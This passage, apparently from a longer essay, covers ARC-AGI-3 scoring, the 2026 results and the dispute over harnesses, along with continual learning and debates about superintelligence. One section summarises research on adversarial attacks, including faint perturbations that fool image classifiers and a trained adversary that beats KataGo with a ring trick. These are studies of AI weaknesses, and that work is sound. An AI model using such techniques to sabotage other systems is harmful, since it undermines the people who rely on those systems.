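If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100 percent, and one that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25 percent. One that takes 100 would score (10/100)² = 1 percent, but to save money the foundation stops the AI once it has used five times the human number of actions, so it would get nothing. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)² = 4 percent. The report gives the highest as 115 percent, although the formula as printed allows 1.15², or about 132 percent. Only actions in the game count, and the model can reason between them with no time limit.

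Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. An AI that matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and then gets stuck scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 25 percent. The game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15 or 40 percent, so an AI can't make up for unfinished levels by using fewer actions on easy ones. The final score is the average across all games.

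An AI that matched people on the introductory level of every five-level game but completed no others would score 1/15, or 6.7 percent. The models that scored below 1 percent in March were therefore failing most of the introductory levels or completing them very inefficiently.

A score of 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 is well above what an average person achieves, because the baseline comes only from people who finished a level, and many testers got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the scoring method makes an average far below 100 percent plausible.

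### The scores in 2026

The table shows how the leading scores changed. Those for March reflect a revised scoring method that the foundation adopted in April.

| Date | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official setup at launch |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
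| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory and what it sees between steps. The autumn scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that doesn't give the harness for each score. Its figure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September, comes from the Provider Adapter, so the later scores probably come from similar setups and should be compared with the 99.9 percent rather than the 62.7 percent.

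Opus 5 might have done better in July with more reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the foundation had only a short testing window and did not run the model at its highest reasoning setting.

The same list shows that skill at still puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain some of that gap, but the gap is so large that the games must also require something the puzzles don't, such as deciding what to try without any examples.

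When the test was new, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The main reason for caution is that developers can build imitations of the games and train on them, the same problem that spoiled the earlier tests. The foundation warns in its report that doing so could raise scores without improving anything else. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, which makes this harder but not impossible. The risk grows the longer the format has been public, so it is probably smaller for Opus 5 in July than for GPT-6.2 in November.

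### The harness dispute

At launch the foundation gave every model the same plain harness, with no tools and little more than an instruction to win. It reasoned that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need people to prepare it for each new task. In support, its report cites harnesses that outside researchers built around three of the public games and the foundation then tried on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one from Duke University. On another it scored 0 percent either way. Neither game is among the three that the foundation names as the researchers' targets, so the Duke harness apparently did carry over to one of them. Its help was therefore unreliable, which is a weaker finding than the foundation's conclusion that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

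OpenAI objected in July that the plain harness wasn't neutral. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarizes a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. With these two changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products.

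Chollet largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge about it, but allows general settings available to every customer. He acknowledges that comparisons are less equal when companies use different settings, but considers this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

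ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, which also cost less. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points higher than Astra's score on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. It also warns against the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two scores come from different harnesses. The improvement on the Standard harness alone was still very large, from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent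 for Astra.

The ability to learn a new game depends on the model and its memory together, much as a person's ability to learn depends on remembering what happened a minute ago. The model's network doesn't change during play, so anything it discovers on turn 5 can help on turn 50 only if some record of it survives. The Provider Adapter supplies this memory by storing and condensing what the model has already produced, but it contains no strategies for these games. The human testers kept their own thoughts from one move to the next, so in this respect the Provider Adapter puts the model in a situation closer to theirs than the Standard harness does.

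Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to OpenAI's rivals. That is a reasonable objection to using the adapter when ranking companies, but not when measuring what Astra can do with its usual memory.

A harness that includes advice about the games is different, because part of the flexibility belongs to the engineers who wrote the advice. Harnesses whose makers say they are general fall in between. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95 percent with the company's own harness, compared with its official score of 30.16 percent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and anyone can adjust a harness to suit the 25 public games. If the result holds up on private games, the jump between July and September came partly from learning how to give existing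 models a working memory.

### How Astra played

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. These figures are for the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort, which scored 98.6 percent overall. The 99.9 percent score came from a slightly lower effort setting. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI to need far more exploration than a person, even in games the AI could solve.

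ARC Prize also studied the notes Astra wrote for itself, which describe each game in a compact code the model invented. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", meaning a series of changes to two mechanisms that the model identified by their color numbers. Other notes record the player's position, what it is carrying and which square operates which control. ARC Prize doesn't say which harness produced these notes, but it was probably the Standard harness, in which the model chooses notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter keeps reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. The figure of 96 percent comes from other runs, so the notes may not explain it. An earlier model, Opus 5, did something similar in July, when it translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports.

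In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and another for the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Astra worked more like Beth, the driver who studies a map, than Alice, who memorizes routes, because it built a model of an unfamiliar world, tested it and extended it when it found something new.

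However, the count of actions leaves out prior knowledge and cost. Chollet's own measure of intelligence counts prior knowledge against a system, and Astra's training gave it far more of that than any person gets from books and games. The 99.9 percent run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. The results show that Astra can learn new games of this kind from very little play, but not that it uses fewer resources overall than people do.

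### Failures that an opponent can find

An average over many games is also poor evidence of how a system copes with someone looking for its weak points. The classic example comes from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph that a network had labeled a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. They added a pattern too faint for people to notice, and the network labeled the result a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

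In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation that networks pick up real features people can't see. They altered pictures so that a network would misidentify them, for example taking a dog for a cat, and then relabeled each picture to match the mistake. To a person, the resulting collection looked like nonsense. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. In one version, with ten kinds of object, it was right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The faint patterns in the altered pictures must therefore contain real information about what cats look like in photographs.

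That makes the mistakes less stupid than they look, but not harmless. A system that relies on features people can't see will sometimes fail where no person would, and in ways people can't anticipate. The explanation is also incomplete. In a reply published the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial pictures whose patterns carried no such information. By 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues had trained a network that withstood a standard attack on about 74 percent of small test images. They found that people would reach only about 90 percent on the attacked images, because some of the alterations make the picture ambiguous.

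KataGo, a freely available program, plays the board game Go far better than any human champion. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well. It let KataGo form a ring around a small group of its stones, then surrounded that ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger to its ring until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

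KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense and two others. The second defense repeatedly trained the program against new attackers, and the third used a different type of neural network. The defenses worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat the three versions in 91, 81 and 78 percent of games. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original ring.

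KataGo was superhuman by every ordinary measure when it lost, so these results are still instructive, even though they are old and concern a program that plays only Go. It had learned from games against itself, in which the ring was never tried. It also couldn't learn from losing, because its network didn't change between games, whereas a human champion who lost to the same odd trick three times would start to look for it. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for this sort of weakness, because its games weren't designed to exploit a particular model's habits. Even with a score of 99.9 percent, Astra could still lose some simple games every time.

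### Learning over months

The games are also short, and their scoring doesn't measure whether a system improves from one game to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues measured something similar in 2025. They divided intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 points each, one of which was storing long-term memories. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems. Both models got zero for storing long-term memories.

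Those totals are out of date. Models have improved at reasoning about new problems, as ARC-AGI-3 suggests, and at mathematics, where they now produce original proofs. The zero has a more lasting cause: the network stays fixed after training. Continuing to train it isn't an easy solution, because new lessons tend to overwrite old ones. The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to any digit. When they taught it to add two, it soon forgot how to add one. Learning steadily without such losses is called continual learning.

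Present systems work around their limited memory with notes, searches of stored files and compaction. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a system's strengths to hide a weakness. The Provider Adapter results show how well one of these workarounds works for a short game, but it is less clear that it would work for a year. If each summary preserved 95 percent of the details that will turn out to matter, only about 36 percent of the earliest ones would be left after 20 summaries. A good summary might lose much less, but someone learning an unfamiliar job often can't tell which details will matter later.

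Some knowledge is also hard to write down. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks us to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. After every mistake, the teacher dismisses the student and writes instructions for the next one. No instructions would enable a beginner to play well on the first try.

A person can be intelligent without being able to form lasting memories. Henry Molaison lost most of that ability after brain surgery in 1953, yet he later scored an above-average 112 on an IQ test. He could follow a conversation and solve a puzzle, but he needed care for the rest of his life and couldn't have learned to practice law. His case shows that adapting to something new over ten minutes is a different ability from adapting over a year, and ARC-AGI-3 measures only the first.

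Longer games offer a little evidence of flexibility. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed*, which takes most people more than 20 hours, and beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The *Pokémon* result is weak evidence because the internet is full of guides to the game. The *Slay the Spire 2* result is better evidence, though the game resembles its predecessor.

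An open world differs from a short game in more than length. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every level has a solution, and the game shows when the player has found it. A person who starts a business can't count on any of this. Customers change their minds, competitors react, and it may take a year to find out that a decision was wrong. Often the hardest part is finding out what people want. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the new Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. That is one commentator's judgment, but the model belongs to the family that scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and games with a single correct goal couldn't have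 revealed the problem.

Scores on short games are still relevant to longer tasks. Someone who can't work out the rules and goal of a ten-minute game is unlikely to work out those of a business, so a system that fails these games probably lacks an ability that long projects need. Passing them shows that a system has this ability, but not that it can keep adding to what it knows.

### Physical skills

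Hendrycks and colleagues left physical skills out of their scoring, and ARC-AGI-3 removes the need for them by letting the player take as long as necessary over each move. Moravec's paradox suggests that these skills will be hard for machines. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams trained programs to control a simulated robot in 50 household tasks, using about 200 human demonstrations of each. The winners, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, scored 26 percent, with partial credit for unfinished tasks, even though the tests were only new arrangements of tasks the programs had already seen.

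Real robots have shown some flexibility. In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence described a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. It made mistakes, and its tasks were simple, such as putting dishes in a sink, but it had learned something more general than the layout of particular rooms. We can't infer how well its successors would do at an entirely new physical skill, such as repairing a bicycle, from how quickly a language model learns a game, or the reverse, partly because the internet contains vastly more text than records of what hands feel.

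### Whether this amounts to human-level intelligence

In February 2026, the month before ARC-AGI-3 came out, *Nature* published a commentary called *Does AI Already Have Human-Level Intelligence? The Evidence Is Clear*. In it, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue that it does. They say general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, which they think language models have shown. They argue that it doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field or resemblance to a human mind, since no person is perfect or has mastered every field, and an alien might be intelligent in its own way. They mention models that solve very hard mathematical problems and assist with research, and a 2025 experiment in which people who had short text conversations with GPT-4.5 and with a human took the model for the human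 73 percent of the time.

Critics such as Gary Marcus doubt that such performance shows general intelligence, because a system trained on an enormous amount of text can do well on tasks that resemble that text and still fail at others. Chen and his co-authors reply that these systems also solve problems that are not in their training data. They don't think the systems' need for so much data is a decisive objection, because how a mind acquired its abilities is separate from whether it has them.

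That reply works for generality, but not for flexibility, which is about acquiring abilities. A month later, the best models scored below 1 percent on games that ordinary people could learn in minutes. The plain harness partly explains those scores, but Claude Opus 4.6 also scored zero on one public game with a harness that had helped it greatly on another. The commentary was premature as a claim about flexibility, even if the breadth it described was real.

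When OpenAI launched Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model with which artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, according to Live Science. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize calls the results meaningful progress toward generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its definition requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, including skills that take people years. It has become hard to argue that the leading systems lack human flexibility on problems that a person can work out in an afternoon at a screen, but nobody has yet run a comparable test on a trade that someone learns over several years, partly by hand.

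## Whether a mind could be more flexible than a human one

Even if machines learn unfamiliar games as well as people do, it doesn't follow that anything could be more flexible than a person. Hardly anyone denies that a machine could learn the same things as people in less time, but people disagree about whether it could learn things that no human can. The answer affects how much a superintelligence would differ from a very quick human.

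### Bostrom's three forms

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarizes the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

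A mind a thousand times faster than a person's would get through 40 years of thinking in about 15 days. It could therefore learn things that a person would not live long enough to learn. If a field took 300 years of study to master, no person could master it, but the fast mind would need less than four months. Speed wouldn't change what a mind could learn given unlimited time, and it can't supply a missing ability. The writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight, and presumably it would not.

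Collective superintelligence is best at tasks whose parts can be done at the same time, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter. Companies are the closest existing example, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* notes that Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful than current human groups. Groups can do things no individual can, such as designing an airliner. But if a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, adding workers can never make it more than ten times faster. Some understanding may not divide at all, since a thousand people could each understand one page of a proof without anyone understanding the whole proof.

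Quality superintelligence is the only form that by definition widens the range of intellectual tasks a mind can do. It can do tasks that people can't do in practice, and it need not be better or faster at the ones they can. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing people with animals, which don't reach human abilities even with intensive training. He also compares people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it.

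Bostrom thinks these differences may matter less in the long run, because each form could build the others. A fast mind could spend thousands of subjective years designing a smarter one, and a smarter mind could design faster computers. In his terms, the three forms have different "direct reach" but the same "indirect reach". This assumes that the first machine can already do the design work, which Vinge's dog could not. Counting indirect reach also makes people look more capable than they are. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that people could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the task. Indirect reach is therefore a poor measure of how flexible a mind is, because it includes everything the mind might eventually bring about through other minds it builds.

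### Universal explainers

David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers" and that other minds, including machines, could surpass ours only in speed and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011; quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*), he responds to the suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If our brains lack only speed and memory, he argues, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If the suggestion is that we could never understand something that another mind understands, Deutsch thinks it amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

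Deutsch's argument depends on his conjecture that people can create any explanation there is. This is a stronger claim than that a brain can run any program, which is also true of an ordinary computer. The success of science gives the conjecture some support, but this evidence is limited because people have only seen the explanations they managed to find. The argument also leaves out the possibility that something has a good explanation that is too large for a human mind to hold.

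There could be far more to learn than a person has time for in one lifetime. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would take about a quarter of a million years to read as much text as Meta used to train its Llama 3 models. Most of that text is repetitive, but no one could understand an explanation with that many essential parts, even if every page were clear. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch confuses what a mind could do in theory with how well it performs. Computers that can run any program are all universal in the same sense, but they differ enormously in what they can do with finite memory and speed.

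Deutsch would give the person more memory and speed. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him on the Dwarkesh Podcast, doubted that anyone could expand a human brain so easily. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objected more fundamentally that having a tool that does something is different from understanding it. Someone could build a gigantic computer that perfectly simulated a human being and still not understand it. Einstein's pencil helped because the important points ended up in his brain, where he could reason with them. The commenter was more open to counting extra hardware as part of a person if it merged gradually and seamlessly with the brain. But a person with a thousand times the usual memory would be poor evidence of what human minds can do, and might well count as a superintelligence.

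Patel also asked whether everyone could explain what the cleverest people can. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driver's license. Deutsch attributes differences between people to what they know. The survey is weak evidence against him, because many of those adults had left school early or were still learning English. But his view is hard to test, since he can explain almost any failure as a lack of knowledge.

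A related claim is that "superintelligence" is a grand name for ordinary intelligence with better equipment, just as a crane lifts more than a person but is still only lifting. Some people who hold this view list what they say are the only basic ways of dealing with any problem, such as reallocating resources or reinterpreting the information. Even if the list is complete, it leaves room for huge differences, since everything a computer does can also be broken down into a few logical operations. They also say that an answer nobody could ever explain to people would be noise, not intelligence. But people can often tell that an answer is right without understanding how anyone reached it, for instance when a new drug works. The claim may be correct about how such a machine would think, but the machine could still do things people can't, just as cranes make it possible to build skyscrapers that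 nobody could put up by hand, however long they had.

### What the chimpanzee comparison assumes

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares see a "clear and qualitative gap" between humans and chimpanzees. They think a similar gap could open between AI and humans, with humans in the chimpanzee's position.

The comparison assumes that the gap between us and chimpanzees is mostly due to our brains and not to culture. This seems reasonable, because a chimpanzee raised in a human family doesn't learn algebra, and even a small band of foragers makes tools and tells stories that no group of apes could.

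It also assumes that the step from ape to human was not the last of its kind, which Deutsch disputes. He accepts that there is a gap but thinks our ancestors crossed a threshold. A fairly small change in design separates a pocket calculator with fixed functions, which can't play chess, from a programmable computer, which can run any program that fits in its memory. Later improvements add only speed and memory. If the human mind is like the programmable computer, no mind could be more flexible than ours in the way ours is more flexible than a chimpanzee's. Both views predict a large gap between chimpanzees and us, so we can't tell which is right by comparing the two species.

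Bostrom also argues that humans are probably near the bottom of the range of minds able to start a technological civilization, because we were the first species to do it. Evolution is unlikely to have stopped at the best possible design, and our brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. This is a good reason to think better brains are possible, but it is less useful against Deutsch, who could say that our minds are universal but slow and forgetful, like the first computers.

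Neuron counts are a bigger problem for Deutsch's view. If people differ from chimpanzees largely in having more of the same brain material, as Herculano-Houzel's counts suggest, then an increase in quantity produced what we call a difference in quality. A machine with vastly more speed and memory than a person might then differ from us in quality too, even if Deutsch is right that those would be the only differences. This is uncertain because differences in wiring between people and chimpanzees may also matter.

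### Human limits that a machine might lack

The table gives rough figures for some limits of the human mind and for what computers can already do.

| | People | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | About four items at once | Hundreds of thousands of words in one model's input |
| Basic speed | Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second | Chips run through billions of cycles a second |
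| Communication | Speech carries about 39 bits a second | Ordinary network links carry billions |
| Passing on a skill | Ten years or more to train each surgeon | One training run, then exact copies |
| Access to own workings | No view of individual synapses | Every number in the network can be read and changed |

These figures don't convert directly into intelligence. A chip does much less in one cycle than a brain does each time its neurons fire, and a language model can overlook a sentence in its input.

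Working memory has the clearest connection with what a mind can learn, as opposed to how fast it learns. People get around the limits of working memory by grouping things, as when an experienced chess player sees a castled king as one item. Grouping works when a problem has parts that can be understood separately. If a cell's behavior depended on forty chemicals that all affected one another, there would be 780 pairs to consider and perhaps no good way to group them. People could write down all the pairs but couldn't think about them all at once. A mind that could might see a pattern that people would miss.

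Copying mainly benefits groups. Training a thousand human surgeons takes ten years each, or 10,000 years of study in all. A machine surgeon would have to learn only once and could then be copied. A fast network link can transmit GPT-3's 350 gigabytes in five minutes. Conveying that many bits by speech would take more than 2,000 years, though a teacher doesn't need to describe every synapse. Genewein and colleagues add that copies can share experience as well as starting knowledge, and that people can pause, back up and restore them. If one copy worked out how to deal with an unfamiliar emergency, all the others could soon know how too.

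People also have little idea how they do what they do. Sotala retells the story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire to little effect. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement. At first he put this down to extrasensory perception. A later interview revealed that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. A program could in principle read the numbers in its own network, but that wouldn't mean it understood them, and language models often give wrong accounts of how they reached an answer. The practical advantage is that someone can copy a network, change one part, test the result and throw it away if it is worse, which nobody can do with a brain.

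Some of our limits may be useful. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, simple models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without this limit might never need to form such models. But even if Lawrence is right that the limit helps, engineers can impose it on a machine if that makes the machine learn better, while people cannot remove theirs.

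### Google DeepMind on the way from AGI to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, which first appeared in June 2026, examines how AI might progress once it reaches roughly the level of a typical person. Its authors include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who devised the formula for universal intelligence. The paper requires much more of a superintelligence than Bostrom does. The system would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. (The experts get old technology so that they can't win by building a superintelligence themselves.) One such system might consist of millions of copies.

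Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which could all contribute at once.

1. Developers could keep increasing computing power, data and the size of models. The report puts the yearly growth at 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms. Multiplied together these give 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10, so ten years of such growth would make effective computing power ten billion times greater. Nobody knows how much ability this would buy.
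2. Researchers could discover a new kind of algorithm, which is almost impossible to forecast.
3. Many AI agents could work together as companies and research institutes do, with far better communication. An AI chief executive could literally talk to every employee.
4. AI systems could improve AI research and so produce better AI systems. They might write better code, add to a stock of reusable knowledge, or divide work more efficiently. Progress could explode or soon peter out.

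The report also lists seven possible bottlenecks. Developers may run out of good training data, or of money, energy and chips. Neural networks trained as they are now may not be enough. Research may get harder. There may be no good way to measure abilities beyond the human level, which would leave training without a reliable signal. Governments or the public may slow development on purpose. Systems that learn from human concepts may be unable to form new ones, a problem the report calls the abstraction barrier.

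Genewein and colleagues give a possible remedy for each of these and leave open which will matter. For example, progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades, but a company with an AI researcher as good as a person could run 18 times as many copies within hours if it moved computers from other work. The copies would still have to wait for experimental results.

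The abstraction barrier is the most important of the seven for flexibility. Suppose someone trained a modern language model on as much text as today's models use, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. They are probably right, but no person from before Newton could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries of observation, experiment and argument, so a fair test would give the machine time and a laboratory. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games show that a model can use a code of its own to describe mechanisms it has never encountered, although those mechanisms are very simple compared with gravity. If the barrier exists, it comes from learning mainly from human text, so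 it need not apply to every machine. According to the report, AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together.

### Problems whose cost doubles

Some limits apply to every mind, however it is built. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates one with the task of counting the ways to set a row of on/off switches without breaking any rule in a list. Each rule involves a few of the switches and might, for example, forbid leaving the first and third off while the second is on. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings, so 100 switches have about 10^30, far too many for any computer to check.

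Speed helps little here. Each added switch doubles the work, so ten more multiply it by 1,024. If a computer can handle 50 switches in a day, one that is a thousand times faster can handle only about 60, and one that is a million times faster about 70. Many practical problems, such as scheduling and designing circuits, have a similar structure.

A better method can help much more than speed. If the 100 switches fall into two groups of 50 that no rule connects, someone can count the settings that satisfy the rules in each group separately and multiply the results. This takes 2 × 2^50 checks instead of 2^100, or about 560 trillion times fewer. The hardest puzzles don't split up like this, but many practical ones have some useful structure, and programs routinely solve industrial problems with a million switches. A more intelligent mind would benefit mainly by finding structure that others had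 missed.

Computer scientists have never proved how hard the worst cases are. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve the hardest such puzzles grows at least as fast as the number of possible settings of some fixed fraction of the switches. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI system had refuted it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* reports that OpenAI said its proof had passed a check in Lean, a computer system for verifying mathematics. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi were helping to organize an independent review.

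If the proofs are correct, the fraction can shrink toward zero as puzzles get larger, but so slowly that the new methods are useless in practice. Dias and Lima calculate that if a constant that OpenAI leaves unstated were 3, its general method would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10^126 switches, whereas the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's method but still estimated that it would overtake the best older ones only at around 2^8,600,000,000 switches. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) treat the hypothesis as false but show that a slightly weaker one, from 1990, would preserve most of the limits that researchers had derived from the stronger one.

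So a limit that many experts believed in for decades was probably wrong as stated, yet machines can't solve larger puzzles than before. The episode also gives Deutsch some support, because people could understand OpenAI's main idea, at least in outline, once it existed. Within weeks of the announcement, Dias and Lima had explained it using only school algebra. But no person had found it in more than 25 years, and Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thought process.

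### Chaos and slow experiments

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they make a forecast useless. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements ten times as precise would then extend the forecast by log₂(10) × 2 days, which is less than a week, and measurements a hundred times as precise would extend it by less than two weeks. In the real atmosphere, greater precision helps less because smaller errors grow faster. Useful forecasts now reach about ten days ahead, and the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that reducing the initial errors tenfold would add at most five days. Sotala notes that similar limits would apply to predictions about human societies.

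However, a mind can sometimes influence a system without predicting it. A pilot can't foresee all the gusts of wind but can land the plane by reacting to them as they come. A faster mind could react sooner and more often, so its advantage over humans might be much greater at influencing a system than at predicting it.

Another limit is the time experiments take. Finding out whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, unless some earlier sign predicts the result. Suppose a research project takes one year of thinking and four years of waiting for results. A mind that thought infinitely fast would still need the four years, so it would save only one year. It could save more by running several experiments at once, simulating some of them or choosing more informative ones.

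Poor feedback also limits expertise. Sotala cites a classification by the psychologist James Shanteau in which experienced weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers and parole officers do not. Forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, but the second group often gets feedback that is late or hard to interpret. A machine doing those jobs would have the same problem, though it could learn from far more cases than one person sees.

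### How far above us the limits are

Sotala concedes that prediction has limits but points out that people may not be close to them. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about limits to intelligence in general. How close people are varies greatly by field. They are already at the limit in tic-tac-toe. With computers, they may be able to forecast the weather to within a week or so of the limit. They are far below it in chess, where programs play much better than the best human players and are still improving.

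The laws of physics allow much more computation than brains perform. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. The brain uses 20 watts, which at that limit is enough power for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, while its synapses pass on perhaps 10^15 signals a second. The first figure is several million times the second, though the comparison is loose because a synapse may do more than handle one bit per signal. Present computers are also very far from Landauer's limit.

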